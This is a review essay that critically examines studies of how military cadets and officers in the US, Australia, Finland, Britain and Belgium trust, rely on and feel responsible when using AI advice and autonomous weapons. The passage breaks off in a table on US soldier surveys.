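Knowledge of AI is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets scored .41 on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, while the matched public scored .25. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the 2022 survey.

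Horowitz and Kahn found in 2022 that reliance on AI first rose and then fell with knowledge of it. People with the least background in AI switched to its advice about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate amount about 25 percent, and those with the most about 16 percent. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets at the stage where confidence in AI has begun to fall as knowledge grows.

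But the regression gives this explanation little support. Participants with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for background. The index of AI background is crude, since it includes whether people have used a translation website and whether they know that it uses AI, and it may have missed what cadets learn in class. Still, if lessons about AI were the main protection, one would expect the index to pick up some of the effect.

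Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the public sample had little or no experience of it, while the cadets had had about two and a half years to watch chatbots make mistakes. This could explain much of why the two groups disagree about whether AI is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They also argue that training is the most important difference between the samples, but they are assuming what the comparison needs to show. Repeating the survey today with young members of the public would address the problem better.

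The cadets were also better at the task. During practice they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have no reason to stick with their answers. In the 2022 experiment, people who got every practice image wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every image right.

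The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores come from only five questions with two possible answers each, so they measure skill poorly. Someone guessing at random would get four or five right almost one time in five. Much of the real difference in skill or attention could therefore remain after the adjustment. Attention may have differed because the cadets were answering an email from their course director, while the public were answering a polling company's survey.

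West Point cadets differ from the public even before they start classes. They apply to a selective academy because they want to become officers, and 59 percent of the sample had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public. The cadets were also 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public. The regression adjusts for sex, but not for country or for the character of people who want to lead soldiers. A survey of cadets in their first week at the academy would help separate the effects of selection from those of training, though randomly assigning some cadets to a course on automation bias would do this better.

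In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point results are evidence against that assumption, whatever caused the difference, so it is risky to treat the many experiments on civilians as a guide to how soldiers use AI.

It would be just as risky to treat the cadets as a guide to how soldiers would act in battle, where a wrong answer can kill. The experiment also could not test whether cadets fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and the other services.

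### Taking orders from a machine

The West Point cadets could overrule the algorithm at any time. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) surveyed American cadets about a wider range of arrangements, including "minotaur" warfare, in which AI directs the people who fight. Lushenko and Sparrow questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars.

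On the Army War College podcast, Lushenko said the research showed that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare, in which machines command people, about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. This implies that they currently trust minotaur warfare less. The senior officers, by contrast, leaned towards minotaur warfare and away from AI in strategy.

This might be because a new lieutenant could soon be on a patrol that an algorithm directs, while a colonel at a war college is more likely to be in the headquarters that sends it. But this is only a guess. A survey of attitudes can show that cadets trust one use of AI less than another, but it would take an experiment with training to establish Lushenko's claim that training would close the gap.

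Kahn and colleagues call cadets "AI natives" and suggest that familiarity with the technology may help them use it well. Sparrow was more doubtful on the podcast. He said people who grow up with a technology may learn that the old fears about it were silly, or may become so used to it that they stop noticing what was wrong. He did not claim to know which was happening with AI. The 2022 experiment provides some support for his warning, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none.

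### Advice about whom to sacrifice

Unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, some choices officers make have no answer that can be checked. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a field study of how 62 American military cadets responded to advice on such a choice. The cadets were almost certainly from the US Air Force Academy, because its review board approved the study and it employs at least one of the study's authors. They were 19 on average, about three and a half years younger than the West Point group.

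For three months, the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and assessed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot assistant with a humanlike face and 21 to a human assistant. Each cadet then considered a war in which soldiers or civilians had to die. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, with compromises in between. Sacrificing all the civilians would result in the fewest deaths overall.

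The cadets chose an option, then read their assistant's written advice to minimise total deaths and chose again. The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, generally towards sacrificing more civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same effect, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their answers after the robot's advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. After the second advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. Of all 62 cadets, 19 finished with an option that protected civilians more than their original choice did, and only one with an option that protected them less.

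The cadets' comments suggest that the robot influenced people who did not trust it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Others described it as useful for intelligence but not for advice. No one with a human assistant doubted that the assistant could reason about morality, though one cadet called his "an idiot". Very few cadets in either group said they were just following the advice. Those who changed their minds usually cited the number of lives saved or soldiers' duty to bear the risks of war.

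These cadets changed their minds far more readily than those at West Point, and the kind of question they were asked probably explains much of the difference. A cadet who can see a tapered wing has evidence against a wrong identification, but nothing in the war scenario could show that the assistant was mistaken. The assistant also gave a reason for its advice, while the aircraft adviser gave only an identification, and a five-option scale let cadets move a little without reversing themselves. These changes should not be called automation bias, because that requires the advice to be wrong, and the scenario gave no way to establish this.

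Robot and human advice had nearly identical effects, but the human group had only 21 cadets, so the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet also received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The advice to protect civilians always came second. It was closer to what most cadets had chosen at the start, and some might have gone back to that choice without any advice.

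## Australian officer cadets and their willingness to serve beside autonomous weapons

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra were surveyed on whether they would go to war alongside armed robots. The American studies concern how people rate a machine or use its advice, while this survey concerns sharing a battlefield with one. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) analysed the answers in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and believed the survey was the largest so far of serving military personnel's views on autonomous technology.

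The academy trains future officers of all three services while they study for a degree. Of the respondents, 45 percent were in the army, 33 percent in the air force and 22 percent in the navy. Nearly all were between 18 and 24, and about 27 percent were women. Galliott and Wyatt worked at the university that teaches at the academy, and the Australian Department of Defence was among their funders. They give no response rate, so it is hard to know whether cadets who liked robots were more likely to answer.

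### Four kinds of robot

The cadets had to imagine deploying in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". Galliott and Wyatt described the robots as "potentially lethal" and gave them four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the robot does | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a human operator to control every function | 3% |
| 2 | Performs some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 6% |
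| 3 | Uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | About 32% |
| 4 | Imitates human-level decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes | About 47% |

About 94 percent of the cadets were willing or somewhat willing to deploy at level one, 87 percent at level two and 51.7 percent at level three. The table's figure for level three is based on 16.6 percent being unsure, the most likely reading of an ambiguous sentence in the article. The figure for level four is an average of the three services' results, weighted by each service's share of the sample.

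Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" of cadets would be unwilling to deploy beside a fully autonomous lethal weapon, but their data don't show a majority in any service. At level four, full autonomy, 41.9 percent of navy respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, as were 48.2 percent in the army and 50 percent in the air force. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted unsure cadets as unwilling, because they do something similar with the army results at level three. They report that 189 of 365 cadets, almost 52 percent, "expressed discomfort", but about 60 of the 189 had only said they were unsure.

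The article's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is a bigger problem. Galliott and Wyatt treat level three as semi-autonomous and say that only level four meets the common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. But a level-three robot decides how to use force in a marked area without direct human oversight, and it would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive if it chose its own targets. A radar-hunting drone of the 1990s could fit that description. If level three counts as autonomous, about half the cadets were prepared to serve beside an autonomous weapon and about a third were not.

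At level four, the system also has human-level decision-making, sets its own tasks, operates in any environment and learns from its mistakes. A cadet who turned it down might have objected to any of these. Unwillingness rose by about 26 points between levels two and three but by only about 15 between levels three and four, so human oversight of the use of force seems to have mattered most to the cadets. The share who were fully willing fell only slightly between levels three and four, from 15.8 to 13.2 percent.

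A few cadets (3 percent) were reluctant even at the lower levels, although the Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets and armed drones that fit those descriptions. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve with such equipment in practice, and suspect that the idea of a lethal robot put them off. That is plausible, but with a share this small, the cadets might also have misread the question.

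Officers seldom choose their equipment, so they may be willing to deploy alongside an autonomous weapon even if they do not support its adoption.

### Differences between the services

At level three, 14 percent of army cadets were unwilling, compared with 9.3 percent in the air force and 7.8 percent in the navy. Navy midshipmen were more willing than the others at level two but less certain at levels three and four. Galliott and Wyatt say the army had the highest opposition at every level, although their figure for the air force at level four is higher than the army's.

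These differences are small given the size of the groups. Only about 180 respondents came from the navy, so the eight-point gap between the navy and the air force at level four could well be due to chance. The army's reluctance at level three is harder to attribute to chance, but it is one of many comparisons in the article.

Galliott and Wyatt argue that the services' cultures cannot fully explain the pattern, because the cadets had spent most of their time training together. But cadets had presumably chosen a service before they arrived, and they knew what kind of job they would be doing. They may therefore imagine different weapons, such as a robot walking behind soldiers for a future platoon commander and one fixed to a ship's deck for a midshipman.

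### Benefits and risks

The cadets also rated how important ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks were to their views on deploying with autonomous systems. These are some of the results:

| Benefit or risk | Rated "important" |
|---|---|
| Less harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians (three separate benefits) | 83–89% |
| New jobs and skills | 33.6% |
| Lower costs | 26.5% |
| Less harm to enemy combatants | Under 12% |
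| Risk to accuracy of targeting and identification | Over 86% |
| Risk to safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Problems of accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

Galliott and Wyatt had expected cost savings to rank high, since military planners often cite them in favour of robots, but the cadets cared much more about who would get hurt. Senior American officers in Lushenko's experiment also reacted most strongly to civilian deaths, which suggests that this concern is not limited to one country or rank.

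Galliott and Wyatt call the low score for harm to the enemy a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. Their concern is reasonable, because the laws of war forbid unnecessary suffering even among enemy soldiers. But the score is weak evidence of indifference, because the cadets were rating influences on their willingness to deploy with a robot. The laws of war also permit attacks on combatants, and a cadet could intend to obey those laws fully without seeing less harm to the enemy as a reason to deploy with one.

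The same share of cadets, 88.5 percent, rated loss of human control and accountability as at least "somewhat important" risks, though they felt more strongly about loss of control. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more cadets feared a system that might "go rogue" than worried about accountability, but "loss of human control" could also mean a jammed radio link or a commander who no longer understands what her machines are doing. Cadets who rated a risk as important did not necessarily think it was likely.

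In *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, Galliott and Wyatt (2021) also asked cadets who should be responsible for an error by a level-three system that was working in its permitted area and according to the manufacturer's instructions. Cadets ranked the possible parties from 1, "most responsible", to 7, "somewhat responsible". They could not answer that a party bore no responsibility.

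### What the survey says about trust

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that perceived safety, accuracy and reliability matter most to cadets' willingness to deploy, and that the academy should build trust by training them with robots. They argue that trust has to start with junior officers. If the lieutenant commanding a rifle platoon is unwilling to deploy beside a robot, her soldiers are unlikely to trust it either, and the platoon may leave it behind.

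This is a sensible account of how small units work, but the survey did not test it. The survey included no enlisted soldiers, and Galliott and Wyatt recommend a follow-up with sergeants and long-serving troops. It also did not vary safety or accuracy to see whether willingness changed, as a conjoint experiment would. People often misjudge what drives their decisions, and few cadets would say in a survey that safety is unimportant.

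In a later article on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that difficulty of use would be less of a barrier to trust than unreliable or opaque decision-making. Supervisors would also need to be able to monitor the systems under their command. They asked about features such as ways to check who had authorised a robot's actions, its planned actions and the confidence level of its decisions. These are more useful to an engineer than a request for a "more trustworthy" robot because they describe things one could build.

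In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka summarize the academy survey more positively, saying that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This fits the numbers for levels one to three better than the claim that a significant majority were opposed, though much depends on what the "right conditions" are.

### Students in 2019

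The cadets answered the survey about three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. They had not seen footage of small drones hunting individual soldiers, and few had probably talked with a machine that sounded intelligent. Either experience could have made them more or less willing to serve beside autonomous weapons. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since, so the 2019 figures should not be read as the views of Australian cadets today.

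The respondents had also not yet led anyone in the field. *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2024) found that Australian Army officers' attitudes to automation came from their shared experience of the army's existing digital systems. An officer who has spent a year getting a command network to work will probably judge a robot differently from a student who has only read about one.

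The survey shows what a generation of officers thought as they entered the profession. That has some value, since most of those cadets should now be junior officers, whom Galliott and Wyatt expected to lead teams that include robots. Surveying them again would show how much their service had changed their views.

### Labels on a camera feed

Later experiments at the same academy measured decisions instead of attitudes. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels from "vision AI", software that draws boxes around objects on a screen and labels them, change decisions to shoot. The Australian Army Research Centre published the work as *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

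The participants were again trainee officers, not soldiers from operational units. Fifty-four took part in August 2024 and another 27 in September. Four of the 81 said they had combat experience and ten had operated a remote weapon, but 68 had played shooting games.

Each participant acted as a gunner guarding a patrol by remote control from 500 metres away, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot. In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the rest, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or none. Shooting was the right decision only if the person produced a weapon.

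The labels had no statistically significant effect in August. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the September group. The labels still had no significant effect. These were the shares of correct decisions:

| Label | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
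| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper attributes these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but they almost certainly cover both kinds of clip, because their averages match its accuracy figures for all clips.

What the person was holding mattered far more. The researchers had chosen an oddly shaped camera, and many cadets mistook it for a weapon. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the statistical model estimates that cadets decided correctly about 94 percent of the time in clear footage when the person held a rifle. When the person held the camera, they decided correctly about 32 percent of the time in clear footage and 20 percent in blurred footage, and would have shot the person the rest of the time.

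Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the cadets as hesitant to fire. They report that cadets were right 96.1 percent of the time when the correct decision was to hold fire, and 68.9 percent of the time when it was to shoot. If half the people were armed, those figures are inconsistent with the overall accuracy of 77.6 percent. They do fit if 68.9 percent is the share of shots that hit an armed person. In that case, the cadets shot about 94 percent of the armed people and nearly 40 percent of the unarmed ones in clear footage, which is the opposite of hesitation.

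### Why the labels made so little difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. The researchers' warning that labels could be wrong may have led participants to ignore the software. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. Participants remained confident in their decisions even when mistaken, and many said they stopped trusting the other labels after catching a wrong one.

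Ignoring the labels was reasonable because they were wrong half the time, as was the advice in the West Point experiment. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 percent of the time.

The experiments were also too small to rule out an effect of the labels. In the blurred cabin clips, the estimated rate of correct decisions about a rifleman in military clothing was 90 percent with a correct label, 87 percent with an incorrect one and 70 percent with none. The gap between having a label and having none is large and nearly meets the usual standard for statistical significance. A box on the screen may make people look harder, whatever its label, or the gap may be noise, since there were only 27 participants.

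An earlier pilot had suggested that AI had some influence on the cadets. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), a Canberra news report, says the cadets went through the scenarios without AI on one day and with it on the next. Any change could therefore have come from practice, a problem that the 2024 experiments avoided by mixing the clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken told McLaughlin that soldiers would have to deal with a system that calls something a gun "when it might actually be a camera with a big lens". In the 2024 experiments, cadets made the same mistake without being prompted by the software.

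### Over-reliance and moral deskilling

The researchers were looking for signs of over-reliance on machines. They discuss automation bias, which they attribute to a kind of mental laziness, and "moral buffering", a tendency to defer to a machine because it spreads the guilt if something goes wrong. Wrong clicks in the laboratory killed no one, so participants had little guilt to spread.

Their longer-term concern is moral deskilling, a term they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, ethical judgment is the skill of noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the result. Soldiers who let software do this for them may gradually lose the skill, which would leave them unprepared when the software fails or cannot help. Some may still lack it in civilian life.

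Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say their results make some ethical concerns about vision AI look premature. They may be right about over-reliance in simple situations, but a session of about twenty minutes cannot show whether a skill fades over years. The task also involved little moral judgment. A cadet who mistakes a camera for a rifle may still have sound views on when it is right to kill. A proper test of deskilling would have to follow soldiers as they used the AI's labels for months, then switch the labels off and give them a morally difficult decision.

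## Staff officers and cadets in Finland, Britain and other European countries

Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed Finnish officers with ten to fifteen years of service, unlike the Australian cadets, who had not yet led anyone. The officers came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and all were attending the General Staff Officer Course, which prepares mid-career officers for senior posts. They answered the survey in 2023 and 2025.

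The survey drew responses from 134 officers, or 69 percent of those invited, compared with 45 percent at West Point. Turunen and Keinonen reasonably call the sample representative of its target group, although officers with little interest in AI may have been more likely to ignore the invitation. Like the American and Australian surveys, this one took place at a school. The officers answered on an online learning platform, and Keinonen, a lieutenant colonel, teaches at the Finnish National Defence University, which runs the course.

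### Command, limits and reliance

The officers rated six statements about AI and cyber warfare on a five-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree", and about 68 percent of them added comments. Three of the statements concern AI:

- Advanced AI "could independently manage" military operations with a narrow and exact scope, and could give soldiers orders while doing so.
- The use of AI "should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring tasks".
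- "I could directly rely on the common operational picture" that an AI system generates in operations across several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace.

A common operational picture is the shared display a headquarters uses to see where its own and the enemy's forces are and what they are doing.

These statements come closer than most surveys to separating support from trust, because the second is about what the army should use and the third is about what an officer would rely on.

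Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support using AI for demanding military tasks, as long as people stay involved in the decisions. They sorted the officers' comments into themes and used words such as "many" and "several" instead of counts, so readers can see which arguments officers made but only roughly how common each one was.

Many officers objected to AI in command, writing that it cannot and should not make decisions for people, especially decisions about human lives, lethal force or legal liability. They were much more comfortable with AI that helps a commander by drafting orders, modelling options and risks, or building a picture of the situation.

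Some officers thought exceptions were possible. One argument was that an AI could give an order as well as a person could when there is practically no alternative, such as when a unit has to take cover from incoming shells. Another was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. The second position is close to the opposite of minotaur warfare, in which machines direct soldiers. Senior American officers in Lushenko's experiment supported minotaur warfare slightly more than his baseline scenario.

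The wording may partly explain the contrast. The Finnish statement describes AI managing an operation "independently", which is a stronger claim than Lushenko's scenario of machines directing people at the tactical level. It also combines managing an operation with giving orders to soldiers, and an officer might accept the first but not the second. The word "could" leaves it unclear whether officers were judging what AI will be able to do or what an army should let it do. Officers probably read the statement in both ways, since some comments dealt with the technology's immaturity and others with ethics.

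Before relying on AI for the operational picture, many officers wanted thorough testing, proof of reliability in practice and an understanding of how the system works. Some thought an AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person and often produce a better picture, but they still wanted a person to interpret it. Others said they did not trust such a system yet but might in future.

These conditions are sensible, but a staff officer would find them hard to check. A Finnish major in a headquarters might have little information beyond the kind of label that swayed the West Point cadets.

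Understanding how a system works may be harder still. Turunen and Keinonen point out that a learning system can change in ways that neither its designer nor its user can trace. If officers insisted on following a system's reasoning, they would have to reject many of the most capable systems. But they already use radar without being able to explain its signal processing, and in practice they need to know when it is likely to be wrong. The officers surveyed were not asked which kind of understanding they meant.

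The officers thought AI useful despite their caution about relying on it. Mononen and Pulkka, in *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods*, asked 48 officers on the same course to rate the technologies that NATO classes as emerging and disruptive. They rated AI the most useful, ahead of big data and communications technology, and of electronics. Few of them can have had much experience of AI in command, because the Finnish forces had tried it mainly in administration and support and were only gradually bringing it into combat units.

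### In the loop or on it

Turunen and Keinonen call the human involvement that Finnish officers wanted "Human-on-the-Loop". Read literally, this means the officers would accept an autonomous weapon as long as someone supervised it.

The comments suggest a stricter view of human control. Officers wrote that people should always have the last word and that responsibility for lethal force should lie with a human. Turunen and Keinonen summarise some of these comments as "human in the loop" thinking. An officer who wants the last word probably wants to approve an attack before it happens, which is much more control than a supervisor has with four seconds to press a stop button. The survey is not evidence that Finnish officers accept supervised autonomous weapons, because none of its statements covered them.

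Turunen and Keinonen also make their own argument, which would weaken the condition of human involvement further. They reason that a commander always decides whether to use an AI-operated weapon, so the decision remains with a human. But a commander decides whether to use any weapon, including one that nobody can recall after launch. If the decision to launch is enough, requiring human involvement rules out almost nothing, and it is hard to see why so many officers demanded it.

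### Lawful, and approved by allies

Officers taking the survey had to assume that there was no legal obstacle to what each statement described, and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. This kept the answers from becoming a debate about treaties. It also meant that officers had to set aside two good reasons for saying no, which were any belief that an AI commander would be unlawful or that it would set Finland apart from its allies.

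The assumption probably made officers more favourable to AI, and allies' approval may have influenced them more than the lack of legal obstacles. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and its officers had good reason to want to work in the same way as their new allies. Allies' approval also suggests that someone has tested the system and found it good enough. It is unknown how much the assumption changed officers' answers, because no group answered without it.

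Even so, many officers brought up liability and criminal responsibility. They may have ignored the instruction, or thought that a lawful system can still leave nobody accountable when it kills the wrong people. If the second explanation is right, changing the law would not be enough to satisfy them.

### Autumn 2025

Officers who answered in autumn 2025 were much less willing to confine AI to routine tasks. In most responses, they said the armed forces should use AI as widely as possible. They argued that other countries are not all as rational as Western ones and will use AI for military purposes anyway, so limits would only give the adversary an advantage.

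Turunen and Keinonen call the change significant but report no statistical test of it, and they do not say how many of the 134 officers answered that autumn. If half of them responded in 2025, about 45 of that group would have written comments. Because each course brings in new students, the survey compares different groups of officers and cannot show whether any individual officer's views changed.

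Between the two surveys, Finland settled into NATO, the war in Ukraine continued, and chatbots became an ordinary office tool. Any of these could explain the difference. An officer who used a language model every week in 2025 may have found confining AI to "routine data collection" out of date. That would reflect a change in what AI meant to respondents, and would be weak evidence of how much risk they were willing to take with it in war.

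The statement also sets a very low limit. Software that suggests a supply route or compares two plans of attack already goes beyond data collection and monitoring, so an officer could reject the limit and still want a person to approve every shot. Several officers called for limits based on a system's reliability, security and usability in each case, instead of a ban on everything that isn't routine. Turunen and Keinonen report no similar change in the answers about AI in command or the operational picture. Support for using AI more widely seems to have grown more than trust in it, so the officers' views changed less than it first appears. That support would still make it easier for a government to adopt AI quickly.

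The possibility that an adversary will use autonomous weapons is a reason to support them, but a system does not become more reliable because Russia has something like it. An army that rushes a bad system into service may lose the advantage it hoped to keep. An officer can accept this and still oppose a blanket limit, because his country cannot improve a technology it has forbidden itself to use.

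Turunen and Keinonen note that American officers gave the same reason for developing military AI. Lushenko's conjoint experiment found that the identity of the other adopter made no difference to trust, which is compatible with officers citing this reason for development.

In a stronger conclusion, Turunen and Keinonen consider it obvious that "a small nation cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives the adversary a significant advantage, and they close by quoting General MacArthur on victory. This conclusion is better read as the view of two experts in Finnish defence than as a finding about the 134 officers. Some of the 2025 comments lean toward it, but the officers never rated a statement about giving up moral limits, and many insisted on human responsibility for killing.

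### British officers and a study of something else

The evidence from Britain is weaker than the literature suggests. Lushenko cites a study of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College in support of his findings: Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. He describes it as a study of attitudes to AI, but it is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above normal human limits.

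Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online. They asked how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were for developing and adopting augmentation. The principles included informed consent, privacy, accountability and respect for international law.

Some of these would matter for AI too. An officer who wants accountability for a drug that sharpens a pilot's attention will presumably want it for software that picks targets. But an army augments its own soldiers, which is why consent and privacy are on the list. Augmentation doesn't raise the question of whether a machine has correctly identified a stranger as an enemy. The study is therefore almost no evidence that British and American officers judge military AI in the same way. The similarity Lushenko sees may exist only because both studies included questions about law and oversight.

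*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, draws on interviews about how AI might fit into battlefield command. The interviewees identified problems with the technology's limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. They also brought up how AI at the front affects the "datafication" of war, the growing tendency to turn everything on a battlefield into data.

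According to the study, AI should make command more agile and give commanders a better view of events, but the process probably won't be smooth or step-by-step. Adopting it is likely to change how command posts are set up, how the army plans to fight and how soldiers see their own profession. A survey about trust can easily miss this last effect, because a commander may believe that an algorithm works well and still dislike the work it leaves her.

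The interviewees included defence practitioners, legal experts and people who lead the adoption of AI. Interviews like these help identify where a headquarters will have problems, but they can't show what share of British officers would trust an AI system or support an autonomous weapon.

British officers know what their leadership thinks about military AI. In City AM's *UK defence chief*, Knighton, the head of the armed forces, says that Britain will have a clear advantage if it keeps up with the latest AI models, and adds, "If we don't, we'll lose." He has created a task force that reports directly to him and can bypass the usual rules on procurement and recruitment. An officer answering a questionnaire about military AI after hearing that speech would probably know which answers the leadership preferred.

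### Drone operators in Brussels

An experiment in Belgium tested whether a person who still makes the decision also still feels responsible for it, which the Finnish officers cared about. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 cadets and officers, with an average age of 26, at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels.

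Each participant played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in a third of the scenarios and clearly wrong in another third. The rest were moral dilemmas in which attacking would probably harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back might lead to the deaths of allied soldiers. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In half the trials, an AI gave a recommendation after they had read the scenario. After deciding, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

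| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. AI advice lowered the rating by about six points on a 200-point scale, so participants still felt largely responsible for what they did. Some of the drop may be accurate, since a commander who takes advice from a lawyer also shares the work of deciding and might reasonably report this. But nobody can hold a machine to account for its share.

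Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely too much on the AI, and they take the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for this. But the ratings measure how responsible participants felt, not how much they relied on the AI, and they are averaged over trials with and without AI. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was justified, 2 percent of those where it was wrong and 60 percent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI or time pressure on these decisions, and they do not state how often the AI's advice was wrong. Their statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks covers only about 28 of the 36 participants, and they do not explain what happened to the others.

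*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a very similar or perhaps the same experiment, fills part of this gap. Cadets and officers again acted as drone operators, and the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Having the AI made them more likely to choose a wrong and morally questionable option that it recommended. Time pressure did not make this worse. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

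This result is more worrying than the drop in the ratings, and it fits what happened when American cadets got advice about whom to sacrifice in a war.

The Belgian group had earlier warned in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) that ratings of responsibility are a poor measure because they are open to social desirability bias, and few officers would like to admit that they felt no responsibility for an attack. So they also used estimates of the time between an action and its effect as an indirect measure of how much in control people felt. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they have acted deliberately.

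The participants in that study were 31 Belgian cadets who had already studied the laws of war. They watched a simulated radar screen with 2,500 squares, 100 of which each represented a group of ten allied soldiers. When an enemy appeared, five allies died if the cadet held fire. Attacking killed the enemy but put any nearby allied group at risk. In each trial, the cadets received either no help, processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or a recommendation. The 2025 paper reports only the direct ratings, so the true effect of AI advice could be larger than six points if participants were reluctant to admit feeling less responsible.

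### Common ground and national differences

The Finnish officers and the British interviewees were both concerned about accountability. The Finnish officers wanted to keep a human responsible for lethal force, which is probably the most widely acceptable position among the officers in these studies. The Belgian results suggest a weakness in this position, which is that an army's rules can make a person responsible without ensuring that the person feels responsible. The Belgian participants made every decision themselves, yet they felt slightly less responsible when a machine had advised them.

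The Finnish officers also accepted a broad role for AI in planning and analysis, and the Turing Institute's study likewise predicts benefits for command. Both groups' doubts were mainly about AI's reliability, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how much it should do beyond giving advice.

Geography may explain the Finnish officers' impatience with limits. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, so its officers have more reason than Belgian officers to think of war as a fight for national survival. Turunen and Keinonen report that Russia's use of AI and cyber capabilities was one of the main arguments for accepting them. The same outlook appears in the answers about cyber operations with uncertain consequences, where officers wrote that a state fighting for its existence takes risks even when it lacks information, but that it should be more careful on the offensive.

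But Knighton makes much the same argument about falling behind, and Britain has no land border with Russia. None of these studies used the same questions with officers in two countries, so apparent national differences may come from the questions. Geography alone also can't explain why Finnish officers answered differently in autumn 2025 than in 2023, since Finland bordered Russia in both years.

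## Enlisted soldiers, air controllers and pilots who work with machines

An infantry soldier who has to carry a drone's spare batteries will probably judge it differently from a staff officer who reads about it in a plan. In December 2023 the US Army's Armaments Center began asking soldiers about autonomous weapons, often just after mock battles. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises answers from more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected at exercises and online up to September 2024.

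The researchers work for the Center, which develops weapons for the Army, and they wanted the answers to guide its engineers. Working there gave them access to troops whom academics seldom reach, but also a reason to hope for encouraging answers.

They used four questionnaires:

| Subject | Soldiers | What the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|
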